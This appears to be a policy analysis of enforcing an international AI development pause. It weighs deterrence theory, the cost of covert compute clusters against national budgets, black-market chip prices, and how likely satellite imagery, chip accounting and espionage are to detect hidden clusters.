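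In the invented example, a hidden cluster at a premium of 3 costs 60, six times what the poor state can spend. If the price of the same capability fell by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite for better algorithms, the state could afford it within two years. The state might gain less from the capability by then if others had moved ahead, but under a freeze they would not have. A small state's budget can therefore keep it from cheating when an agreement begins but not later, even if the treaty and the state's wealth stay the same.

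### Severity and certainty

The inequality belongs to a tradition that began with the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) holds that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On this view, criminals differ from other people in their costs and benefits, but not necessarily in their basic motives.

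Becker asks which mix of detection and punishment deters crime at the lowest cost. If offenders are indifferent to risk, deterrence depends only on the probability of conviction multiplied by the punishment. Halving the probability and doubling the punishment then deters them just as well, and saves money on police and courts. Society would therefore do best to push the probability towards zero and raise the punishment enough to compensate.

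A treaty based on this reasoning would use few inspectors and threaten severe punishment. With *B* at 500 and a premium of 3, a loss of 4,500 would bring *p\** below 9 percent. Becker's state can set a punishment by law and impose it on a convict, but no authority stands above the United States and China. The states that discover a breach would have to carry out the punishment themselves and would suffer losses of their own in doing so.

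Gan's model includes that difficulty. A country that discovers a secret advance can resume its own development or stay paused, and in the main example it does better to resume. Gan then uses the far higher risk from the scenario that supplied much of the model's calibration, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. The leading country would then rather stay paused and fall behind, so its threat to race is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. Scher expected fear of AI to make governments readier to attack a cheating country's infrastructure, but in Gan's model the same fear makes them less ready to punish that country by racing it.

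Research on crime also gives reason to doubt that severe punishment can make up for a low chance of detection. Nagin's review of the evidence, *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on visible policing, changed less. In Florida, researchers found no significant sudden fall in offending at 18, when offenders become subject to much harsher adult courts. California's law imposing at least 25 years for a third serious offence had a moderate effect. Arrest rates were about 20 percent lower among people with two qualifying convictions than among comparable people with one. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) report considerable evidence that crime responds to policing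 and to attractive legal work, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment.

In Becker's model, offenders respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity only if they like risk. A state considering a hidden cluster doesn't need to like risk to respond this way, because if the cluster is discovered it loses the benefit, *B*, as well as suffering the penalty, *S*. A 10 percent rise in the probability of discovery, *p*, therefore reduces its expected gain by a tenth of *p*(*B* + *S*), while a 10 percent rise in *S* reduces it by a tenth of *pS*. When *B* equals *S*, the rise in *p* has twice the effect. If other states can't close the cluster they have found, the two effects are equal, because the cheating state keeps *B*.

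Punishment may still matter a good deal, because much of the evidence concerns additions to prison sentences that were already long. Nagin describes an experiment in which a credible threat of a short time in jail strongly encouraged people to pay overdue fines, and stresses that certainty deters only when something unpleasant follows. If governments respond similarly, which nobody has shown, a small but certain penalty would have the most effect on a great power that now expects none, while doubling a penalty that a small state already greatly fears would add little.

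The certainty of punishment also depends on several stages. In a criminal case, it is the product of the chances of arrest, prosecution, conviction and sentence. After a treaty breach, other states have to find the cluster, convince one another that it is a breach and agree to act. If discovery is certain to bring one state a loss of 500 but has only a one-in-five chance of doing so for another, the second state's expected loss from discovery is 100. At a premium of 3, its break-even probability of discovery is 0.73, compared with 0.44 for the first state. Inspectors could therefore deter the first state but not the second, even if they were equally likely to find either state's cluster.

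### Cheats who do not want to be found

Inspections can influence a cheat who weighs the benefit of cheating against the risk of being caught. Cryptographers call this kind of cheat a "covert adversary". In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell study parties that distrust each other but want to compute something jointly from their private data. Earlier work usually assumed either that everyone follows the rules while trying to learn what they can, or that an attacker will do anything. Protocols for the first case protect too little, and those for the second are inefficient. The covert adversary falls between these two cases, and Aumann and Lindell think many businesses, politicians and diplomats behave this way.

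Their protocols guarantee that honest parties will catch any attempt to cheat with at least a fixed probability, called the deterrence factor. In the basic version, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the computation and the other opens one at random to check it, which gives a deterrence factor of one half. Using ten copies raises it to nine tenths. A cheater may still succeed, but accepting that risk makes the protocol far more efficient than one with full security. A treaty that tolerates some chance of a hidden cluster involves a similar tradeoff.

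Aumann and Lindell tie the chance of detection to the chance of cheating, because someone who cheats 1 percent of the time can be caught at most 1 percent of the time, however good the checks are. Similarly, *p* is the probability that other states find a cluster if one exists, which may be high even when years of inspections have found nothing.

A treaty can't match the protocol's guarantee of a minimum chance of detection. In the protocol, cheating has to take place inside a computation that the honest party can check, and the honest party never accuses an innocent one. A hidden cluster lies outside the monitored system, and ambiguous evidence may let the cheat deny it. The comparison also assumes that the cheat fears exposure, which may not be true. Embarrassment won't restrain a government that is prepared to break the agreement openly, and such a government resembles the attacker who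 will do anything.

### When inspectors respond

Treating *p* as a fixed number leaves out the inspectors' own choices. Tsebelis, in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), contrasts two decisions. Someone without an umbrella who is deciding whether to stay at home faces a chance of rain that does not depend on that decision. A driver deciding whether to speed faces police who are also making a decision. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for analysing the second decision as if it were like the first.

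Inspection games model the decisions of both the inspector and the inspected party. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces them to arms control studies in the 1960s. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives a minimal version. The inspected party gets 0 if it complies, gains 2 if it violates without being inspected, and loses 1 if it violates and is inspected. The inspector loses 2 if a violation goes unnoticed, gains 1 if it catches one, and loses 1 if it inspects a party that complied.

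No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always came, the other side would comply. Inspections would then be wasted, so the inspector would stop, and violating would become worthwhile again. In equilibrium, both sides randomise. The inspector comes two-thirds of the time, so violating gains the other side nothing on average. The other side violates a quarter of the time, which leaves the inspector indifferent between coming and staying away.

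Raising the violator's loss from 1 to 4 reduces inspections but not cheating. The inspector now needs to come only a third of the time to remove the gain from cheating, but the violation rate stays at a quarter because it depends on the inspector's payoffs, which have not changed. In the more general formula that Kolokoltsov and colleagues give, a larger fine reduces violations, but only because the inspector collects it. States that punish another state for a hidden cluster usually incur a loss by doing so.

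If treaty members behaved like this, doubling *S* would achieve less than the first table suggests, because they would relax their inspections in response. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) reply that Tsebelis's result holds only in some cases. The result also fits repeated, routine offences better than a great power's decision to build a hidden cluster. Two governments may face that choice only once in a decade, so a violation rate of one quarter, which has a clear meaning for thousands of drivers, can at most describe how unsure each government is about the other.

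Inspectors do better if they can commit to a strategy in advance. In von Stengel (2014), *Recursive Inspection Games*, an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to cover, and the other side can count the visits. If the inspector commits to the right random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as visits remain. With one visit for two periods, and a penalty for being caught equal to the reward for cheating, the inspector should use the visit in the first period a third of the time. When that happens, the other side cheats in the second period because no visits remain.

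A treaty could include such a commitment and provide for inspections indefinitely. However, von Stengel assumes that a visit during a violation always uncovers it. Inspectors searching for a hidden cluster must decide where to look as well as when, but the cluster is there every day, so if they miss it once they can still find it later.

### Whose gains, whose losses and whose odds

The inequality treats a government as one person who calculates averages correctly. Gan simplifies in the same way, assuming that governments are neutral towards risk and leaving out any separate contest between laboratories and their governments. Risk neutrality is doubtful when the stakes are this large. A risk-neutral government would be indifferent to an even chance of winning or losing 500, because the average is zero. But a government that would not survive the loss might refuse even at far better odds,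 and one that expected to lose power anyway might accept far worse odds.

A leader's own gains and losses may also differ from the nation's. Suppose the leader of the state in the first row would enjoy the whole benefit of 500, suffer only half the loss and pay none of the price. The break-even probability, which was 0.44 at a premium of 3, rises to 500/750, or 0.67. A military service or a ministry could reason in the same way about a project that enlarged its own budget. Divisions within a government can also help the treaty, since officials who expect to bear the loss have a motive to stop the project or expose it. Whether the risk of detection deters a state therefore depends partly on who in its government has to approve the cluster.

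Leaders decide whether to cheat based on what they believe *p*, the probability of detection, to be. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) finds that the perceived certainty of punishment is the most important influence on whether people obey rules, but also that deterrence tends to be an expensive way to gain a little compliance. A government with a break-even probability of 0.44 will cheat if it believes the chance of detection is 0.30, even if the true chance is 0.60. Officials running a secret project have reason to give their leader the lower figure, and secrecy limits how many people could correct it.

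## Whether national budgets can bear a several-fold premium

The invented examples in the last section set *K*, the price of an open cluster, at $20 billion. At late-2026 prices, about $16 billion would buy an American cluster of 500,000 H100-equivalents. Whether a government could pay three or five times as much depends partly on the size of its economy, on which parts of the bill secrecy raises, and on whether enough chips are for sale at any price.

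### The price of an open cluster

Analysts usually price a large cluster by its IT power, the electricity its computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its database of AI data centers, uses $38 billion per gigawatt. Servers and network equipment account for $26 billion of that, and land, buildings and utility works for the other $12 billion. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power alone, which is nearly the same price when converted to IT power.

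Estimates from other sources differ more. Epoch AI typically estimates $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, including cooling. *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates about $24 billion for an American data center. One reader objected that Nvidia's chief executive usually cites $40 billion to $60 billion. ChinaTalk warns that its results are extremely sensitive to hardware prices, which vary widely and which companies don't publish.

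A price per unit of computing power is more useful here than a price per gigawatt. The largest AI data center by computing power is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts it at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, 946 megawatts and $35.8 billion. That is about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, with roughly $22,000 for hardware and $10,000 for everything else. The unit price seems to be falling. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the leading system of March 2025 had 200,000 chips and $7 billion of hardware, or $35,000 per chip.

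Chinese prices are harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents and $6.4 billion. That is $79,000 per H100-equivalent, two and a half times the figure for Colossus 2. But Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to all hardware, so the difference reflects how much power Huawei's chips need, not what Huawei charges for them.

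A rough check gives a lower figure of about $40,000 per H100-equivalent, including construction, which is a quarter more than the American price. ChinaTalk prices a Huawei system of 384 Ascend 910C chips at about $8 million. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) counts each chip as 0.76 H100-equivalents, so the system equals about 290 H100s. It draws nearly 600 kilowatts, and construction in China costs around $6 million per megawatt, so housing it adds about $3.6 million.

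Running costs add little to the total. At the electricity price and utilisation rate Epoch AI assumes in its model of a one-gigawatt American site, power costs about $600 million a year, less than 2 percent of the purchase price. Hardware lifespan matters more. In the same model, the yearly cost of owning and running the site rises from $8.5 billion with ordinary lifespans to about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasts only three years. The calculations below therefore spread the whole purchase price over three years and leave out electricity.

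### The part of the bill that secrecy raises

Secrecy need not make everything dearer. Let *s* be the share of an open cluster's price that goes on hardware, *h* the premium on the hardware and *r* the premium on everything else. The total premium is then

*m* = *sh* + (1 − *s*)*r*.

If hardware is 60 percent of the bill and only the rest costs five times as much, *m* is 0.6 + 0.4 × 5, or 2.6. ChinaTalk's split gives 2.7 for an American site and 2.5 for a Chinese one. Epoch AI's split, which the table uses, gives 2.3. With that split, a state that bought hardware at the ordinary price would have to pay almost fourteen times the usual amount for everything else to reach a total premium of 5.

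| Premium on hardware | Premium on everything else | Total premium *m* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) supports the same conclusion for ordinary data centers. It modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt site in ten countries and found that national differences in labour and land costs have little effect, because IT equipment makes up most of the capital cost and sells at similar prices worldwide. It also modelled a long war in the Gulf that delayed construction in the United Arab Emirates by a year, raised building costs by 20 percent and added a war-risk premium to insurance. Returns there fell to only about 8 percent below those in the United States. Secrecy would raise a site's costs much more, but the increases would also fall on costs other than IT equipment,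 which are the smaller share of the total.

The price a state pays for chips therefore matters more than the price of an unusual building.

### Whether chips bought covertly cost more

The best evidence comes from China's black market in Nvidia chips, which American export controls created. In November 2026, sellers in Shenzhen were offering servers with the banned B300 chip for as much as $3.4 million, five to six times the American price (Ferreira 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). That implies an American price of $570,000 to $680,000.

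The markup had grown quickly. Chinese traders told the Financial Times in June that the price of a B300 server had more than doubled in six months from 4 million yuan (about $570,000 at seven yuan to the dollar), as reported in TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). So unless American prices have moved a lot, the premium on a banned server rose from little or nothing at the end of 2025 to fivefold eleven months later.

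Enforcement appears to explain much of the rise. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that the price of servers with the five-year-old A100 chip tripled to as much as $82,000 after a crackdown on smuggling and a freeze at customs. Some buyers were repurposing gaming hardware instead. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that one Shenzhen vendor sells to Russians and Iranians as well as Chinese buyers.

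These prices are a poor guide to what a treaty violator would pay. They are asking prices for small lots, and they reflect scarcity more than the cost of secrecy, since the sellers advertise fairly openly. A government that wanted tens of thousands of chips would push the price up further, though it might instead deal directly with a manufacturer and pay much less. The market exists because Nvidia is still making chips in enormous numbers. If an agreement stopped production or tracked every new chip, black-market sellers might have almost nothing to sell.

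A great power could also avoid the market by taking chips that its own companies or agencies already hold. Its hardware premium in cash would then be close to 1, and its total premium closer to 2 than to 5. It would still lose the work those chips would otherwise have done in the declared programme. That loss is large in China, where a banned Nvidia server can fetch several times its American price. But a state with no stock of its own has to find the cash as well, so the premium is probably highest for the states least able to pay it.

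Apart from the black market, there is very little evidence about the size of the premium. In the only published model, from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a covert arrangement costs about three times as much as a normal one. That result comes from a simulation, and there is no real project to check it against for the full cost of secrecy, including guards, cover stories and wasted effort. Premiums of 3 and 5 are therefore assumptions with some support. A premium of 10 would be hard to justify from current evidence, but equally hard to rule out for a state that managed the project badly.

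### The bill set against national budgets

The next table uses $32,000 per H100-equivalent. The smaller cluster, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, would have matched the world's largest AI data center in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, though the computing power of the largest has doubled every seven months since. The larger cluster would have a little under half the computing power of Colossus 2. Figures are in billions of dollars, with the annual average over three years in brackets.

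| Size of cluster | *m* = 1 | *m* = 3 | *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 3.2 (1.1) | 9.6 (3.2) | 16 (5.3) |
| 500,000 H100-equivalents | 16 (5.3) | 48 (16) | 80 (26.7) |

At a premium of 3, the larger cluster would cost $60 billion, or $20 billion a year, at the rough Chinese price of $40,000, and nearly $120 billion at Horinger's $79,000.

Three years is a plausible period for the spending. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major open project takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates, and a secret one would presumably take longer. Spending would be uneven because chips usually arrive at the end of construction. If the owner of the larger cluster paid for all its hardware in the final year, at a uniform premium of 3, that year's bill would be about $38 billion, more than double the annual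 average.

The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP at its peak and the Apollo programme about 0.8 percent, which Epoch AI converts to $122 billion and $244 billion a year in today's economy. The table below compares the two clusters with seven national economies. Its last column gives the size of cluster each state could buy, at a premium of 3, if it spent 0.4 percent of its GDP a year for three years, matching the Manhattan Project's peak share. GDP and military spending are round figures for about 2024, in billions of dollars, and are suitable only for comparing orders of magnitude. Iran's figures predate its recent war with the United States, and outsiders can only guess at North Korea's.

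| State | GDP | Military spending | 100,000 at *m* = 3, yearly share of GDP | 500,000 at *m* = 5, yearly share of GDP | Cluster for a Manhattan-sized effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 3.8 million |
| China | 19,000 | 310 | 0.02% | 0.14% | 2.4 million |
| Saudi Arabia | 1,100 | 80 | 0.3% | 2.4% | 140,000 |
| Israel | 550 | 47 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 70,000 |
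| Pakistan | 400 | 10 | 0.8% | 6.7% | 50,000 |
| Iran | 400 | 8 | 0.8% | 6.7% | 50,000 |
| North Korea | 30 | unknown | 11% | 89% | 4,000 |

The United States and China could pay for anything in the table. Even the larger cluster at a premium of 5 would take less than 3 percent of American military spending and less than 9 percent of Chinese. The premium would have to exceed 22 before that cluster cost the United States as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did at its peak. For China the figure is about 14 at the American unit price and 11 at the rough Chinese price. No evidence suggests premiums that high, so the argument that price alone would deter either country fails unless the useful size is in the millions.

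The sums look smaller still beside private spending. The biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of US GDP, and companies and governments worldwide will spend almost $1 trillion, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The largest annual cost in the budget table is 4 percent of the American companies' total. Those companies may be near the limit of what they can pay for out of earnings. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. A government, by contrast, can draw on taxes and does not need its cluster to earn a return.

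Saudi Arabia and Israel could afford the smaller cluster without much strain. At a premium of 3, it would cost about 4 percent of Saudi military spending and 7 percent of Israel's. The larger cluster at a premium of 5 would cost a third of the Saudi military budget and more than half of Israel's. Saudi Arabia could spend more than its annual budget by drawing on its sovereign wealth fund, which holds several hundred billion dollars. Israel has no such reserve, so to build the larger cluster it would have to give up a large part of its conventional forces or raise taxes enough for every household to notice.

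Even the smaller cluster is a serious burden for Pakistan and Iran, at about a third of one country's military spending and 40 percent of the other's. Their GDP also overstates what they can pay, because most of the bill is for imported hardware and sellers want foreign currency. Pakistan has so little foreign currency that it depends on loans from the International Monetary Fund, and North Korea's shortage is more extreme.

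Small clusters remain affordable. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents at a fivefold premium would cost $1.6 billion, or a little over $500 million a year for three years. That is about 0.13 percent of GDP for Pakistan or Iran, and a little under 2 percent for North Korea. Pakistan and North Korea have paid for nuclear weapons, so a government that believed its survival depended on the cluster might find the money. Price stops poor states from hiding large clusters, but the protection this gives depends on how much computing power a dangerous project needs, and that amount is falling.

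### Chips as the scarcer budget

Share of GDP, the measure used in these tables, may be the wrong one. A government can raise more money by taxing, borrowing or printing it, but it can't produce more AI chips at will. If chips are the limit, the burden of a hidden cluster is better measured as a share of the country's chip stock.

For the United States, the two measures lead to the same conclusion. Pilz and colleagues found that the country hosted about three-quarters of the AI supercomputer performance in their dataset in early 2025, and Colossus 2 alone now has more than twice the computing power of the larger cluster considered here. The country therefore has enough chips, although private companies own most of them and Washington would have to buy or requisition them.

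For China, a hidden cluster would take a much larger share of Huawei's Ascend 910C sales than of GDP. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of these chips by the end of March 2026. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents made only from 910Cs would need about 132,000 of them, or 15 percent of that total. A cluster of 500,000 would need 658,000, or 73 percent, but would cost China at most 0.14 percent of GDP a year. The Manhattan-sized effort in the table would pay for 2.4 million H100-equivalents, which would require about 3.2 million 910Cs, three and a half times as many as Huawei had sold.

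The Horinger site, which was built in the open, shows roughly how large a commitment a cluster of this size is for China. Cottier and Bye estimated its power capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment, then used sales records to work out which chips probably filled the buildings. They estimated that it holds about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910B, equal to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is about 7 percent the size of Colossus 2 and used 11 percent of the 910C stock. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to be somewhat larger than Horinger, which Cottier and Bye think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed, so removing that many chips from the declared economy would be noticeable.

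More money would not quickly produce more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, puts Huawei's output at about 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, falling to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, and that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. ChinaTalk notes that the technology company Tencent had plenty of money but cut its capital spending by a quarter in one year because it could not get enough chips.

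China's shortage may not last, however. Epoch AI projects that the gap in usable memory will shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold by 2028, although Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory will grow. The shortage is also partly a result of American policy, which could end it sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exports of three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Diverting chips would be painful for China if a treaty took effect during the shortage, when its stock is small, but not if the treaty followed several years of exports.

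Smaller states face both the shortage and the expense. Cottier and Bye count a B300 as about 2.5 H100s, so a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would take 40,000 B300s, or 5,000 eight-chip servers. The servers alone would cost $17 billion at the top Shenzhen asking price, slightly more than the budget table's figure for the whole cluster at a premium of 5. Stan reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale after a new American rule, which is a lot for a grey market but a fraction of the 40,000 needed. Saudi Arabia might have the $17 billion but be unable to find enough servers to buy.

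### Spending the money without anyone noticing

A cost that is small relative to GDP can still be large relative to the budgets a government can keep secret. The United States publishes only a total for its intelligence spending, which was a little over $100 billion in 2024. A hidden cluster costing $3.2 billion a year would take about 3 percent of that total and could pass for a satellite programme, but one costing $26.7 billion would take about a quarter. Congressional committees approve the classified budget, so their members would have to either stay silent about the breach or fail to notice that a quarter of the money had been moved to a new project.

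Legislators might stay silent, as congressional leaders did about the Manhattan Project. In 1944, War Department officials told a handful of those leaders what the money was for, and most other members voted for it without knowing. But that was during a world war, and no treaty forbade the weapon they were funding. A president who asked for the same silence in peacetime, to break an agreement the country had signed, would give political opponents a scandal and a motive to expose it.

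The other governments in the table face different checks on their spending. China's legislature does not contest the budget, and a Gulf ruling family can direct a sovereign fund with little outside scrutiny. For both, the main financial constraint would be the risk of exposure through the accounts of the chip makers, builders, banks and power companies they paid, some of which are listed on foreign stock exchanges. Pakistan is more exposed than either because the International Monetary Fund examines its public finances as a condition of lending. A poor state can therefore have a smaller secret budget than its total spending would suggest.

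A large purchase is also easier to hide when others are buying a lot. Companies and governments spend almost $1 trillion a year on data centers, so $16 billion a year for a hidden cluster is less than 2 percent of the market, and a supplier might not find the order unusual. But if a treaty halted most new construction, the same order would be one of the largest remaining.

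## How likely a hidden cluster is to be found

A government that could pay for a hidden cluster and keep the payments out of its public accounts would still have to hide the chips, the building and the people. Nobody has published a test of detection methods against a state trying to conceal an AI cluster. Estimates of the detection probability, *p*, therefore rest on how well analysts find sites that nobody is hiding, on rough counts of missing chips, and on opinion.

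### What satellite images show

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that other states could find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, mainly by satellite, if the owners didn't try to hide them, but they expect smaller facilities to be much harder to detect. They reason that a cluster of 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but gives off some 10 megawatts of heat, which requires cooling towers normally used for far bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs only the sort of cooling equipment that hospitals and supermarkets have.

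The figure of 10,000 is based on only one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that tries to recognise data centers in satellite images. It identified every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts). Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of larger sites. This number matters because a program that misses a quarter of such sites would still have about a 1-in-18 chance of a perfect score on ten sites, but less than a 1-in-5,000 chance on thirty.

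The four misses also leave a gap between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be well below 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that analysts might find smaller facilities with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have methods that open research does not reflect.

But recognising a data center in a chosen image is easier than finding one in a whole country. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads. According to Epoch AI, some ordinary data centers also lack the visible cooling equipment that analysts look for, even with tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects such data centers to become rarer as chips draw more power.

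Epoch AI's search is larger than Clymer's. Epoch AI estimates that the sites in its database held 46 percent of the world's AI computing power on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten used an earlier figure, 15 percent of chips. Neither percentage is a detection rate, because Epoch AI usually starts from a company announcement, a news story or a permit, and a hidden cluster would have none of these. It also gives priority to large, recent sites, so many others are missing from the database only because nobody has looked for them.

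Analysts may need little information to find a data center. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county and quickly recognized the buildings because they knew what Amazon's other sites looked like. A leak that named the county where another country had hidden a cluster might be almost as useful.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with images of two large sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found that the announcements and images were inconsistent. This suggests that treaty monitors could use images to check what owners tell them. But the study covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, five to ten times Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold of 10 megawatts. It also discusses an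 objection that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz raised in 2024, that images reveal little about the number or type of chips indoors. An image might therefore identify a suspected data center without showing whether it trains AI models, and someone would still have to look inside. Pilz and Heim had earlier estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, which Koopmanschap and Barten call a likely undercount.

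All these results concern sites in plain view. For clusters that a state actively hides, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out sizes of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. This range is their judgement, and no experiment supports either end. They do not estimate the probability of finding such a cluster.

### How many chips a count would miss

Chip accounting doesn't depend on what a building looks like. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database attributes 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, to named companies. Epoch AI did this without tracking individual chips. It estimated total sales largely from chipmakers' revenue, then divided them among buyers using Nvidia's statements about its biggest customers, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. The database doesn't cover where the chips are.

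Koopmanschap and Barten suppose that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This limit is less reliable where a government can requisition chips from its own companies, because a ledger of owners might still list the chips under a company's name after the government had moved them.

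A physical count is much stronger evidence. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. More than a third were apparently missing. The count did not show where they had gone, and Epoch AI allows that none may have reached China.

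That case is part of the closest thing to a real test of chip controls, the American attempt to keep advanced chips out of China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing computing power. To estimate the total from known cases, Epoch AI assumed that about 25 percent of smuggling is uncovered, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, drawing partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave about 530,000. A second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and the volumes they handle, gave about 700,000.

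The smuggling figures show that hundreds of thousands of chips can disappear from official records while a powerful government is trying to stop it. They probably overstate what a state could hide under a treaty, because American officials were policing sales abroad and had no right to count chips inside Chinese buildings. Discovery often came late. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments, but this helps a prosecutor more than a state trying to stop a cluster before it finishes its work. Trade statistics can add to the evidence from investigations. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia.

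So far, estimates of how many chips would escape a treaty are matters of opinion. In his reply for MIRI, Scher guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and adds that Washington could be confident that at least that share of China's chips had been located.

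The second claim looks too strong. A commenter under AI Futures Project's *Plan A* quotes the underlying estimate that a competent Chinese effort, started a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent (an 80 percent interval) of the *world's* AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had about 9 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. If that share stayed the same, 1.4 percent of the world total would be about 15 percent of China's computing power, and the United States would have located only the other 85 percent. The project's staff admit substantial uncertainty about covert projects and say that many staff members had different intuitions.

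The next table compares the estimates. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the Plan A row applies the plan's percentages to that stock.

| Estimate | Missing or hidden stock | Conditions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | About 1 million chips | Public information, no treaty | Judgement, starting from a model of ownership |
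| Epoch AI | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | Export controls, no treaty | Model with an assumed detection rate |
| Scher | 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents | MIRI's treaty in force | Guess |
| Plan A | 22,000 to 310,000 H100-equivalents | Plan A in force, China diverting chips in advance | Model with judged inputs |

None of these is a measurement. People have measured narrower things: the classifier's hits and misses, the buildings in Epoch AI's images, chipmakers' revenue and the chips in particular smuggling cases.

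The Plan A range could still include enough chips for three clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The project's median for its own scenario is far higher, at 1.5 million, which fits its percentages only if the world has more than 100 million by then. One of the plan's defenders stressed that this figure does not allow for the chance of finding the chips later. Searching later would be essential, because even a very good count on the first day might miss enough chips for a large cluster. Inspectors who found a gap in the count would not know whether it came from one cluster, a hundred small ones or a clerical error.

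### Insiders and spies

Someone who works on the project could reveal where the chips are, perhaps after being recruited by a spy. In the AI Futures Project's discussion thread, the commenter who wanted to dismantle the chip industry put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70 percent. This is a guess without a method or time period. The commenter was also imagining governments far more alarmed about AI than today's, which would presumably spy harder.

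The size of the AI workforce makes the guess plausible. MIRI's draft treaty puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000 and suggests that the group critical to frontier work numbers in the hundreds. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If a secret project recruited fifty of the few hundred leading researchers, a foreign intelligence service that kept a list of them might notice.

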